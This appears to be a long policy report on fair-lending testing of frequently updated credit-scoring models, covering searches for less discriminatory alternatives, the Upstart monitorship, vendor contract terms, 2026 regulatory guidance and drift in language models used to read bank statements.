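Choosing the model with the best measured AIR from many candidates exaggerates the gain. Suppose 100 candidate models all have a true AIR of 0.88, and chance moves each one's measured AIR by about 0.01. The best will typically measure about 0.905, and the apparent gain will disappear on new applicants. A lender that searches monthly could report such a gain each time.

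Laufer and colleagues tested how much of the reduction in disparity carries over to new data by repeatedly choosing the least discriminatory of 100 candidate models and measuring it on data not used in the search. On a census dataset about income, the disparity fell for every type of model, and random forests also became more useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset with little disparity to begin with, the reductions were not statistically significant. The search picked the candidate that was best on the new data between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% for a random choice.

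Even a successful search can reject a candidate that later proves fairer than the model chosen. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a lender for having considered and rejected such a candidate. They think evidence from after launch is a poor basis for judging the original choice but may help in choosing a replacement. A lender that updates its model often can use that evidence soon after it becomes available.

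Gillis and colleagues also checked their alternatives on new data, and 15 of the 18 still had a smaller disparity than the original model. But in all 12 tests on the two credit datasets, the alternative exceeded the original's approval rate for would-be defaulters by more than the search had allowed. In ten of those tests, it also rejected fewer creditworthy applicants, so some lenders might still have accepted the alternative.

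Gillis and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their test data did not come from a later period. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) tested models on a different population from the one used for training. They trained four types of model to reduce the approval gap between women and men, using mortgage data from Suffolk County, which includes Boston. In a more rural part of greater Boston, the gap rose from 8.7 points to 30.6 for logistic regression, and from 1.1 to 2.7 for the model that held up best. The gap also rose for all four models trained on income data from California and tested in Tennessee. In both experiments, the fairest model in the training area was not the fairest in the new area. They did not test models trained without a fairness goal, so it is unclear whether the fairness training still helped.

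*Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) also warns that an alternative chosen for one population may be more discriminatory in another. None of these experiments tracks alternatives through a lender's successive model releases, so they cannot show how quickly an alternative's advantage fades in practice.

A lender could use its own records to measure how much of the reduction in disparity usually lasts. For each of several past dates, such as two years ago, it would take the data it had then, run the search as it would have at the time, and score the following months' applicants with the chosen model. It could also measure the loss in performance, because many of those loans have since been repaid or defaulted. For a new release, the lender can measure the AIR within a month. But if defaults take a year to appear, a lender that updates monthly will have replaced the model about twelve times before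 it can measure that loss.

### Making a model look fair

*D-Hacking* is named after the practice of choosing, by accident or on purpose, a model that looks fair only on a particular sample. In one experiment with mortgage data, logistic regression had an average gap of 20 points over ten random splits, about twice that of the other three types of model. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the lowest of the four. A lender that reported only that split could make logistic regression look like the fairest option.

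*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two tricks. A company can add or remove protected groups from the analysis, or it can try different fairness measures until the model passes one. Frequent updates give a lender more opportunities for both. It could report the AIR in March and a gap in error rates in April, and readers couldn't see a trend. *D-Hacking* recommends that companies register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. The lender should also use the same groups and measures across releases.

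### A tolerance at every release

A 1% tolerance for lost performance can compound across updates. If the lender measures the loss against the model in use and every update uses the full tolerance, performance after twelve updates is $0.99^{12}$, or 89%, of what it was. A KS of 0.50 would fall to 0.44. The lender can avoid this by measuring the loss against the most accurate model it can train on current data, which keeps each update within 1% of the best performance possible at the time.

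A lender needs to compare disparity with an older benchmark. Suppose the most accurate model's AIR falls from 0.86 at the first release to 0.80 at the last, and the search at each release finds an alternative with an AIR 0.05 higher, which the lender adopts. The lender can document a successful search for every release, yet the AIR of the models it uses has fallen from 0.91 to 0.85. It would see this decline only by comparing each model it chooses with the reference release.

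The candidates should also include the previous release. If it still performs within the tolerance on current data and has a smaller disparity than the planned update, it is a less discriminatory alternative.

Upstart and its monitor also disagreed about the tolerance, and neither courts nor regulators have set a number for it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development wrote in 2020 that companies need not accept "materially greater costs", as *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* recounts, and in 2023 that some increased cost does not rule out an alternative. The Consumer Federation of America (2024) complained that the CFPB had given too little guidance on how to search.

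Some lenders accept no loss of performance to reduce disparity, although, by the vendor's estimate mentioned earlier, they may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it. The vendor asked Black and colleagues why a loss too small to matter for the business is too large to accept for reducing disparity.

The extra loss from using an alternative can be small, even though it begins at launch and adds to the decay that a lender may accept because retraining costs money. Suppose a model loses 5% of its performance over 20 months at a steady rate, and the lender then retrains it. An alternative that starts 1% lower and decays at the same rate reaches the same level after 16 months. The lender can keep its usual minimum by retraining four months earlier, and its average loss rises only from 2.5% to 3%.

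The argument is weaker against a lender that retrains every month. At the same rate of decay, its model loses only 0.25% between updates, so the lender has shown only that it accepts a very small loss. Even this lender has no good reason to reject an alternative over a difference it can't measure. With 10,000 loans, including 1,000 defaults, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.009. Two similar models tested on the same loans share much of that error, but a difference in the sixth decimal place is still meaningless. The vendor's figures come from a single interview and don't show how much decay lenders typically accept.

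### Using race data to choose a model

Many lenders worry that using race data to reduce a disparity is itself disparate treatment. No method described here needs an applicant's race to score an application. Drop-one analysis and wider searches use race data to compare finished models, while penalties and adversaries use it during training.

Lawyers interviewed by Black and colleagues disagreed about how firms may use demographic data when building a model. One said that people in the industry don't believe they may factor demographics in directly. At another firm, lawyers approved a search that measured each finished candidate's disparity and used the result to decide what to try next. They were satisfied that the firm was not directly interfering with the model. A vendor said regulators had never fully approved many of the newer methods. Black and colleagues disagree with the view that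 the law forbids any use of group data in model development, but they found that fear of breaking the law keeps lenders using weaker methods.

Such searches could be allowed on the grounds that every applicant still faces the same rule and that developers choose among equally good models anyway. The objection is that the lender picks a rule because of its effect on racial groups, and with monthly updates it makes and records that choice twelve times a year. Recent policy may increase this worry, because the CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead of disparate impact, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender may now see less reason to search and more risk in keeping records that mention race.

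If a lender uses BISG estimates of race to compare thousands of candidate models, the search will favor models that look less discriminatory because of errors in those estimates, such as models that approve more white applicants in mostly Black neighborhoods. This risk grows with the number of models compared. The lender should therefore check its chosen model on applicants whose race it knows, if it has any.

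The search also has to consider several groups at once, and an alternative that helps Black applicants may hurt women or Hispanic applicants. One engineer described having to check a two-by-seven grid of demographic groups. The more groups the lender tries to protect, the fewer alternatives improve outcomes for all of them.

### At every update or after an alarm

Searching at every update adds little work if the developers already train many candidate models to find the most accurate one, because measuring each candidate's disparity is a small extra step. A strict separation between modelers and fairness testers makes that step slower. A lender that waits for an alarm does fewer searches but leaves a growing disparity in place for longer. In the earlier twelve-month example, the expected fall in the protected group's approval rate did not reach two standard errors until release 7, and the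 lender would still have needed time to find and approve a replacement. According to NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, the CFPB's position in 2023 meant that even after testing thoroughly before launch, companies could be in trouble if they failed to monitor and update their models.

A full search every month can change decisions for no good reason. If two equally good candidate models disagree about 5% of applicants, switching between them changes those applicants' outcomes without making lending fairer.

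The best arrangement is probably a small search at every update and a full one when an alarm sounds or the vendor adds variables. The small search would start with the previous release's settings and try a few dozen variations. The lender should switch to one of them only if its advantage also appears on a second set of applicants.

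## What happened when a monitor tested a lending model that kept changing?

From December 2020 to March 2024, Relman Colfax tested Upstart's lending model while Upstart kept updating it. The firm found an alternative with a smaller disparity that it would probably have recommended, but Upstart replaced the model before the firm finished its analysis.

### Who agreed to the tests

Upstart's machine learning model considers loan applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, concluded that lenders like Upstart charged people who had attended minority-serving colleges more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but Democratic senators wrote to the company with related concerns.

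That December, Upstart, the SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organization, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*. All three believed that public reports on a real lending model would help the debate about AI in credit.

Before Relman Colfax began testing the model, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, with an adjustment that made minority-serving colleges equal to the others on average. Relman Colfax didn't test the earlier version, so its results don't show whether these changes helped.

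### What the monitor could see

Relman Colfax and its statistical consultants had far more access than outsiders normally get. Upstart gave them its list of variables, data on its borrowers, its estimates of their race and sex, and the software that turns scores into prices. The consultants built a copy of the scoring model to search for alternatives, and could retrain promising ones in Upstart's systems. But Relman Colfax explained in its final report that the safeguards for confidential information made the work much slower than a company's internal testing. The public reports also omit the adverse impact ratios (AIRs) and give only whether each was favorable, adverse or below 0.90.

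One model served many banks with different rules. An applicant first had to meet at least one bank's minimum requirements, such as a credit score. The model then predicted the risks of default and early repayment, and pricing software converted the predictions into an interest rate. The applicant got an offer only if that rate was no higher than the maximum at a bank whose requirements they met.

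The same scores can therefore produce different AIRs at different banks. A lower maximum rate acts as a stricter cutoff, which tends to lower the AIR, as in the earlier credit score example.

Relman Colfax based its 2021 results on one representative bank, which made a large share of the loans and had the highest maximum rate. Relman Colfax also assumed the same loan amount and term for every applicant. These simplifications made the calculation manageable, but approval gaps were probably larger at stricter banks.

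### The disparities in 2021 and 2022

The monitor calculated disparities for the first quarter of 2021, and Upstart reported its own for the first quarter of 2022. An AIR above 1 is favorable to the group, and one below 1 is adverse.

| Applicants | First quarter of 2021 | First quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Below 0.90 | Below 0.90 |
| Hispanic | Favorable | Adverse, but not below 0.90 |
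| Women | Adverse, but not below 0.90 | Adverse, but not below 0.90 |
| Asian | Favorable | Not reported as adverse |
| Aged 62 or older | Favorable | Not reported as adverse |

The clearest change is for Hispanic applicants, but model updates may not be the cause. Relman Colfax did not repeat Upstart's calculation for 2022, and Upstart may have used a different method. The mix of applicants, the banks' limits, Upstart's adjustments for the economic cycle, or the errors in the BISG estimates of ethnicity could also have changed. Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the AIR fell from 1.01 to 0.99 or from 1.10 to 0.91.

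Neither Upstart nor its monitor published a comparison that isolated the effect of the updates. That would have required running the early 2021 release on the 2022 applicants, with the same prices and bank limits as the later release.

The model's scores may also have shifted. In the first quarter of 2021, the standardized mean difference (SMD) in predicted default risk between Black and white applicants was within the monitor's limit of 0.30. In the third quarter, Relman Colfax found that the SMD in risk scores was above the limit. Pricing and the banks' maximum rates can't explain this, because they apply only after scoring. A change in applicants could explain it, and the firm may not have measured exactly the same score both times. The firm described the two quarters as consistent because the AIR for Black applicants was below 0.90 in both.

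### An alternative to a model no longer in use

The monitor searched for a less discriminatory alternative because the AIR for Black applicants was low. It trained many versions of the model with different variables and settings, and tested them on 100,000 applicants from the first quarter of 2021. Relman Colfax published the results in September 2022 and focused on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4.

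| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| AIR for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Change in applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The error measure covers both default and early repayment, and its scale is confidential. Upstart would have gained from either model because it earns a fee on each accepted loan. The banks and investors that fund the loans would have expected less profit. But these profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model was exactly right about every borrower. In a separate check on loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models predicted too many defaults. Model 2 was about as good as the existing model at predicting default alone.

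Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but by then Upstart had updated its model. The firm didn't want to recommend an alternative to an outdated model, so it recommended that Upstart test each new release for disparities, search for alternatives if it found a significant disparity, and adopt any alternative that performed comparably. The firm never completed its last check on Model 2, which would have tested whether the model predicted risk less accurately for some groups.

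Model 2 may still have been useful after the update. It was a list of variables and settings, so Upstart could have retrained it on newer data and compared it with the new release. Relman Colfax published no such comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have remained.

The CFPB had a similar problem in the same year. In November 2020 it had given Upstart a *no-action letter*, which protected the company from fair lending charges over its algorithm. In return, Upstart had to notify the agency of significant model changes and test the model periodically for adverse impact, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020). On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the agency that it planned to add many new variables. When the CFPB wanted time to review them, Upstart instead asked to end the letter, saying it needed to make changes "promptly"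 as credit markets shifted, according to regreport.info's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022). The CFPB ended the letter that June. The CFPB had a right to advance notice, but Upstart could avoid a delay by giving up the letter's protection.

### The uncertainty-range test

To use the recommended procedure, Upstart needed a rule for deciding whether an alternative model performed about as well as its own. Relman Colfax based its rule on how much the measured error of Upstart's model varied.

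Upstart measures error by cross-validation. In the monitor's version, this meant dividing past borrowers at random into five equal parts, training the model on four and measuring its error on the fifth, then repeating the process until each part had served once as the test. The standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where $k$ is the number of parts and $s$ is the standard deviation of the error across them. For Upstart's model, the standard error was 10 points. If Upstart repeated the process with different borrowers from the same population, the average error would therefore fall within 10 points of the original about 68% of the time. Relman Colfax treated an alternative as comparable if its average error was within that range. Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed, although Model 4 would have passed under a 95% range of 20 points. The firm chose the narrower range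 because it was easier to defend.

Upstart used a different test for its own updates. It retrained the current model on the same new data as the candidate, then compared the two models' errors on the same parts of the data, making at least 15 such comparisons. Upstart would generally adopt the candidate if it was significantly more accurate, typically by at least one point.

A simplified example with five parts shows why the two tests can disagree:

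| Error on each part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 970 | 985 | 1,000 | 1,015 | 1,030 | 1,000 |
| Alternative | 974 | 990 | 1,005 | 1,020 | 1,036 | 1,005 |
| Difference | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The current model's average has a standard error of about 10.6 points, so the alternative easily passes the monitor's test. Some parts of the data are harder for both models to predict, and subtracting one model's error from the other's removes that shared variation. The average difference therefore has a standard error of only about 0.3 points, and on Upstart's test the alternative is almost certainly less accurate.

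Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate, but it doesn't show whether a five-point difference matters to the business, which was the monitor's question. Relman Colfax argued that Upstart accepts this much uncertainty whenever it launches a model, so it could hardly call an alternative within the same range unacceptable.

The monitor's test has a weakness of its own. The range depends on the number of parts the lender uses in cross-validation, even though that number has no bearing on how much accuracy a business can accept losing. Relman Colfax calculated that using 15 parts instead of five would shrink the range to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just pass.

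The monitor also checked whether a small difference in error lasts. It trained a baseline and an alternative on about four years of loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five parts. This supports the monitor's view that small differences may not matter after launch. But the evidence is limited because the monitor had used data up to early 2021 to choose which variables to remove, so information about the test period indirectly helped the alternative. The test also used a simpler model than Upstart's and included only borrowers whom Upstart had approved.

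### The impasse

By the final report in March 2024, Upstart had adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but not the uncertainty-range test. Upstart argued that the test was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. The company depends on money from banks and investors, who care a great deal about accuracy, and considered its position different from a traditional bank's. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, told American Banker that bank regulators had never indicated they were comfortable with less accurate predictions of default.

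Relman Colfax replied that an alternative will often look slightly worse on the measure the original model was built to optimize. A lender that accepts only alternatives that are exactly as accurate will rarely adopt any, and its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". Stephen Hayes, a partner at the firm, told American Banker that people are probably fooling themselves if they expect half a percentage point on a development measure to decide whether a lender makes a profit.

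The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, and noted that some lenders accept larger losses of accuracy than the monitor had proposed. Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this. In a joint statement with the two advocacy groups, Upstart (2024) maintained that its measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. The company had also proposed a special program with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to help design or endorse it.

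Upstart agreed to search for alternatives whenever a group's AIR was significantly below 0.90. It also developed a search method based on adversarial training, which it considered more effective. To limit costs, it planned to use this method to reduce disparate impact only when the AIR fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax recommended using it whenever the AIR fell below 0.90.

The final report covers ongoing testing only briefly. Upstart tests for disparate impact before every update, and Relman Colfax advised all lenders to test regularly, "as models in production are monitored". The firm did not say how often, and it did not recommend comparing each release with a fixed earlier one. A fall in the Hispanic AIR from 1.10 to 0.91 over several updates would therefore not trigger a search.

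### How Upstart updates and tests its model now

Upstart still changes its model often. The *Letter to Shareholders* in its 2025 annual report states that the company updates the model "throughout the year" and highlights only the major updates, but it doesn't give the total number of updates. The latest major version, Model 25, came out at the end of 2025. Its training data include past applicants who did not borrow through Upstart, matched with similar loans they took elsewhere. This partly fills the gap left by selective labels, but not for people whom every lender rejected.

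Upstart's fair lending page describes fairness testing "on an ongoing basis", again without a schedule. The company shares the results with its lending partners, which number more than 100 according to Upstart's *The State of Fair-Lending Testing*. It also claims that the model becomes fairer over time because it learns from the repayments of borrowers whom traditional lenders would have rejected. The claim is plausible, but checking it would require disparity figures for successive releases, and the page gives none.

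Upstart does publish yearly figures, but they don't show its model's AIR. According to its *2025 Access to Credit Report*, the model would approve 52% more Black applicants and 41% more applicants overall than a hypothetical traditional model with seven inputs. Black applicants therefore gained more than average, but their AIR could still be below 0.90 if it was low enough under the traditional model.

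These figures can't show a trend either, because the applicants and the traditional model may both have changed. In 2024 Upstart put the increase for Black applicants at 116%, American Banker reported, but the drop to 52% doesn't show that Upstart's model became less fair. For 2025, Upstart trained the traditional model on loans made up to that December. It also applied the version of its own model launched in December to the whole year's applicants, so the figures don't describe the decisions most of them received.

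*Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026) reports that Upstart plans to make its own national bank the main lender on its platform, in place of its partner banks. If more loans then follow one bank's rules, it will be easier to separate the effects of model updates from the effects of differences in the banks' limits.

### Lessons for other lenders

An outside monitor's search for an alternative model can take longer than the lender keeps a version in use. Relman Colfax published its alternative 21 months after its appointment, although part of that time went into building the copy of the model and designing the tests. With those tools in place, a search could be much faster. A lender can avoid most of the delay by searching before each launch, as Upstart agreed to do when disparities are significant. An outside monitor could help by saving the variables and settings of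 an alternative that has been tested, and retraining that alternative whenever the lender updates its model.

The parties disagreed about what to do with an alternative once they had found one, so faster testing would not have resolved the impasse. Before they see any alternatives, a lender and its monitor should agree on how much accuracy to give up. Otherwise they may have the same argument at every update.

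The Upstart case can't show how common these problems are, because Upstart volunteered for the tests and few lenders run a machine learning model for so many banks. A bank that replaces its scorecard every three years might still have been using the tested model when the monitor published its results, so it could have adopted the alternative.

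## Who can see a vendor's updates, and who has to test them?

The lender is mainly responsible for testing a vendor's updates, because it still answers for its credit decisions even if another company built the model. But only the vendor knows for certain when the model changed and how. Relman Colfax had unusually broad access to Upstart's model and still fell behind the updates. A bank that buys a model often sees much less, perhaps a score for each applicant, the main reasons for it and some documentation.

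### What each side can measure

A typical division of information looks like this:

| Information | Vendor | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Code, training data and variables | Yes | Often only a summary |
| Date and content of each update | Yes | Only if the vendor reports them |
| Scores | For every client's applicants | For its own applicants |
| Cutoffs, overlays and final decisions | Only if lenders report them | Yes |
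| Names and addresses, for estimating race | Sometimes | Yes |

The vendor's main advantage is the number of applicants it sees. In the earlier twelve-month example, a half-point fall in the protected group's approval rate was only 0.3 standard errors for a lender with 10,000 applicants a month. The same fall would be about 2.0 standard errors for a vendor that pooled fifty such lenders. But the vendor would need each lender's cutoff and overlays to work out who gets approved.

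Pooling can also hide a problem that affects only a few lenders. Suppose an update lowers protected applicants' scores only in the range around 650. At the five lenders with cutoffs near 650, the protected group's approval rate falls by five percentage points, and at the other 45 it doesn't change. The pooled fall is again only half a point, which the vendor might consider too small to matter, but each of the five lenders would see a fall of about 2.9 standard errors among its own applicants. A vendor's fairness report on all its clients therefore can't replace the lender's own test. But a lender that doesn't know about the update might spend weeks looking for the cause in its advertising or its mix of applicants.

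A lender can find out about some updates that the vendor doesn't announce. Every day, it sends the vendor the same set of test applications. A conventional credit model gives identical inputs an identical score, so a different score means that something has changed. If an update changes the scores of a share $s$ of applicants, the chance that it changes none of $n$ randomly chosen test applications is

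$$(1-s)^n$$

If an update affects 1% of applicants, a lender with 300 test applications has about a 5% chance of missing it. Most retrainings change nearly every score slightly, so a few applications may be enough if the vendor doesn't round the scores too much. The method fails if the vendor adds fresh credit bureau data to each application, because the inputs then change too. It also shows only that the model changed, not whether the change affected any group more than another.

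### What bank regulators expect

On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on managing model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, now bases the timing of validation partly on how often and how much a model changes. Validation checks that a model works as intended and generally comes before first use. A bank that urgently needs a model may use it before validation, under tighter controls.

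The regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. They still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, to validate the model or hire someone to do so, and to keep monitoring its performance. They don't say that the vendor should notify the bank of each update.

A bank could follow all of this and miss a growing disparity. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", which could include the cost of a discrimination lawsuit, but it does not mention fair lending. Its main check on a model in use is to compare predictions with actual outcomes. A model that predicted defaults slightly better every month would do better on this check even if its adverse impact ratio (AIR) was falling. The definition of a model also excludes fixed rules with no statistical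 theory behind them, such as a minimum-income overlay, which can lower the AIR as much as a change in the model can.

The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models. Smaller banks are probably more likely to buy a model than to build one, so many of the banks that depend most on vendors are outside the guidance's main audience. The guidance isn't addressed to nonbank lenders.

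The guidance also doesn't bind the banks it covers. It states that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though a footnote adds that regulators may still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound banking. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) similarly says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely for leaving out a check that the guidance describes.

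The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, along with an appendix on compliance issues. The regulators plan to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI.

### What Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, have gone further than the bank regulators. Any lender that sells to them, bank or not, must follow their rules by contract. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, has warned that a system may comply with the law at launch but become biased as it updates, according to Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders*.

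Freddie Mac's *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) describes in a single paragraph its new framework for AI and machine learning, which took effect on March 3, 2026. The detailed requirements are in section 1302.8 of Freddie Mac's guide for lenders. Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, a law firm comparison, lists the main ones. Lenders must monitor their systems on an ongoing basis for bias and declining performance, hold regular internal and external audits, and separate the duties of the people involved. They must also cover Freddie Mac's losses from their use of AI. National Mortgage Professional's *The Algorithmic Servicer* (2026) explains that the section also applies to AI inside vendors' platforms that the lender neither developed nor fully controls.

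The monitoring requirement comes closer than anything else in these rules to a test for growing disparities, but it is vague. The summaries of it by Cooley, KPMG and the trade press give no measure of bias, no limit and no schedule. A lender could argue that it complies whether it calculates its AIR once a year or tests every release.

The audits may not help much either. Cooley reports that lenders must measure them against NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001. Both are information security standards and contain no test for lending disparities. KPMG's *GSE Guidance on AI* (2025) describes the audits more broadly, as covering bias and performance as well as security. Ncontracts, which sells vendor management software, says in its blog post *Mortgage Sellers and Servicers* (2026) that Freddie Mac doesn't define AI. A lender and its vendor may therefore disagree about whether the rules cover a tool.

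Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a two-page letter issued on April 8 and effective from August 6, is less specific. It requires lenders to have written AI policies that comply with the law and to review them at least once a year. If Fannie Mae asks, lenders must disclose what AI they use, for what purpose and with what safeguards. The April text does not explicitly require bias testing, ongoing monitoring of outcomes or notice of a vendor's updates. Fannie Mae updated the letter on October 21, 2026, according to its *Selling Policy Communications*.

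A yearly policy review is slow for a model that changes every month, since twelve releases can pass between reviews. For vendors, the April letter requires controls "no less protective" than those for the lender itself. Under this clause, a lender has to hold its vendor's models only to the testing schedule it sets for its own, which could mean testing at every update or once a year.

Under these rules, a lender with poor AI governance may have to pay fees or buy back loans, and could lose its approval to sell mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to *The Algorithmic Servicer*. KPMG expects lenders to respond by demanding contractual proof from vendors. At present, many lenders depend on vendors to have data security protocols in place, according to a product owner at the vendor Lender Toolkit quoted in National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*.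 The rules apply only to mortgages connected with the two companies, so they give a lender that buys a model for personal loans no such leverage over its vendor.

### Contract terms that make updates testable

Best Law Firms advises mortgage lenders to revisit their vendor contracts to get enough information about how AI systems work, how they change and how the vendor tests them. A lender needs more specific terms to catch a disparity that builds up slowly.

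The most basic is notice, which means the vendor tells the lender before each update what it is changing, such as the training data, variables or settings. Fannie Mae gave lenders 110 days' notice of a change to its own rules when it announced on November 4, 2026 new eligibility rules for manually underwritten loans sold to it on or after February 22, 2027. AI vendors may be less forthcoming. Ncontracts warns that they quietly introduce new capabilities as "enhancements".

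A notice clause can fail even if the vendor obeys it. If the contract requires notice of any update that changes more than 3% of decisions, and each monthly update changes 2%, the vendor never has to report one. After a year, however, as many as 24% of decisions could differ from those of the reference release. The limit should therefore apply to the total change since the reference release, which would pass 3% at the second update if each update affected different applicants.

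The vendor should also attach a version label to every score, and the lender should store it with the application, along with the cutoff and overlays in force that day. Without labels, a lender has to compare calendar months, and a month may include scores from two releases. If the vendor switches releases two-thirds of the way through a month and the AIR drops from 0.92 to 0.86, that month's figure will be about 0.90, and the lender won't see the full drop until a month later. Labels are even more useful when a vendor tests a new release on a random tenth of applicants, because the lender can then compare two releases on similar people at the same time.

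A version label is misleading if it stays the same when part of the system changes. A product name like Upstart's Model 25 can cover many smaller updates, and a scoring model's version number may not change when the software that prepares its inputs does. A vendor can solve this by using a *hash* as the label, a short code computed from the files that in practice changes if anyone alters even one character. The hash has to cover the input software and any data tables as well as the model.

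Some lenders may be wary of keeping such detailed records. *The Algorithmic Servicer* points out that model versions and review histories may have to be handed over in a lawsuit. But a lender that doesn't keep them can't reconstruct how it made a disputed decision.

To score new applicants with the reference release, the lender needs access to that release but not to its code. The vendor can keep it running and return its score for each applicant alongside the current release's score. This stops working if the vendor shuts the old release off to save money or stops collecting a variable that the old release needs. A vendor might also rebuild an old release later and get something slightly different. The lender can check for this by having the rebuilt release score some old applications again and comparing the results with the scores the lender originally stored, which should match exactly.

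The vendor can also score a fixed file of the lender's past applications before a new release goes live. The lender then applies its own cutoffs and compares the results by group, without seeing the vendor's code or telling the vendor anyone's race. The vendor might launch a slightly different version from the one that scored the file, so the lender should compare the hashes of the two versions. The scores might also arrive too late. If they come on Thursday and the vendor switches releases on Monday, the lender may have time to measure the disparity but not to decide what to do about it.

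A contractual right to delay or reverse an update solves the timing problem, but it is probably the most expensive term for a vendor with many clients. If the vendor updates every month and lets each lender wait up to three months, it may have to keep four releases running at once. A small lender is unlikely to get this right unless several clients ask for it together. A delay can also do harm, since the update might correct an error or narrow a disparity.

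Reversing an update is often only a partial remedy. In the twelve-month example, going back one release would restore only half a percentage point of the six that the protected group lost. To undo the whole decline, the lender would have to return to a year-old reference release, which may predict defaults less well. Neither step helps applicants already rejected unless the lender reviews their applications again.

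In National Mortgage Professional's *Governing AI In The Post–Reg B World* (2026), the lawyer Ronald Gapp recommends a tested "kill switch" for AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. A lender that switches off its only credit model this way needs a fallback, such as an older release or human underwriters.

### Language models that change without notice

A lender or its vendor may use a large language model for tasks such as reading documents or verifying income. The model often runs on its developer's servers, and the developer can change it without telling the lender or the vendor.

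Developers commonly offer dated versions, which are meant to stay the same, and a general name that always leads to the newest version. A vendor that uses the general name gets every change automatically. A vendor that uses a dated version can test the next one before switching, but must switch when the developer retires the old one.

Even a model that never makes a credit decision can affect the AIR. Suppose a lender approves 60% of both Hispanic and white applicants and uses a language model to identify income in their bank statements. After an unannounced change, the model stops counting irregular payments from app-based work as income. Among applicants who would otherwise be approved, 30% of Hispanic and 15% of white applicants have such payments, and a fifth of the applicants with these payments lose approval. The approval rate falls to 56.4% for Hispanic applicants and 58.2% for white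 applicants, which lowers the AIR from 1.00 to 0.97.

The credit model and its version label have not changed. Testing on a fixed file of past applications would also miss the new error if the file stored each applicant's income as a number, because the error occurs before that number is produced. To detect it, the lender has to include the original bank statements in the file and run the whole process on them.

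The rules for these systems are inconsistent. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, including language models, and lets each bank choose its own controls for it. The guidance still covers a conventional credit model that uses a language model's output, and the quality of the credit model's inputs is one factor in its risk. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's requirements do apply to generative AI, according to *The Algorithmic Servicer*. A bank might therefore have a contractual duty to govern a tool that reads bank statements for mortgages, but not when it uses the same tool for personal loans.

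Gapp considers annual fair lending testing a generally reasonable baseline but recommends more frequent reviews for AI agents, because their behavior can change over time. Language models also need a different test from conventional credit models, since they may give different answers to the same input even when nothing has changed. The lender first has to measure this normal variation. Suppose it runs 1,000 bank statements through the model twice, and 2% of the income figures differ. A month later it runs them again, and 4% differ from the first run. That is 40 statements, about 4.5 standard deviations above the expected 20, so the model has almost certainly changed.

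The lender then has to check whose figures changed. If 200 of the 1,000 statements belong to Hispanic applicants, the overall rate of 4% could be 8% for them and 3% for everyone else.

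## What can continuous monitoring detect, and how quickly?

In the twelve-month example, continuous monitoring would probably catch the rising disparity in month 5 or 6. It also works when the vendor doesn't announce its updates, because it tracks the lender's decisions rather than the model's version number. But it works this fast only for approvals, prices and scores, because defaults and any measure of error by group take months to appear.

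### What a lender can measure, and when

| Measure | When the lender has it |
|---|---|
| Scores | At once, for every applicant |
| Approvals | At once, for every applicant |
| Prices and credit limits | At once, for applicants who get an offer |
| Missed early payments | One to three months after the loan |
| Defaults, and errors by group | Often a year or more after the loan, and only for approved applicants |

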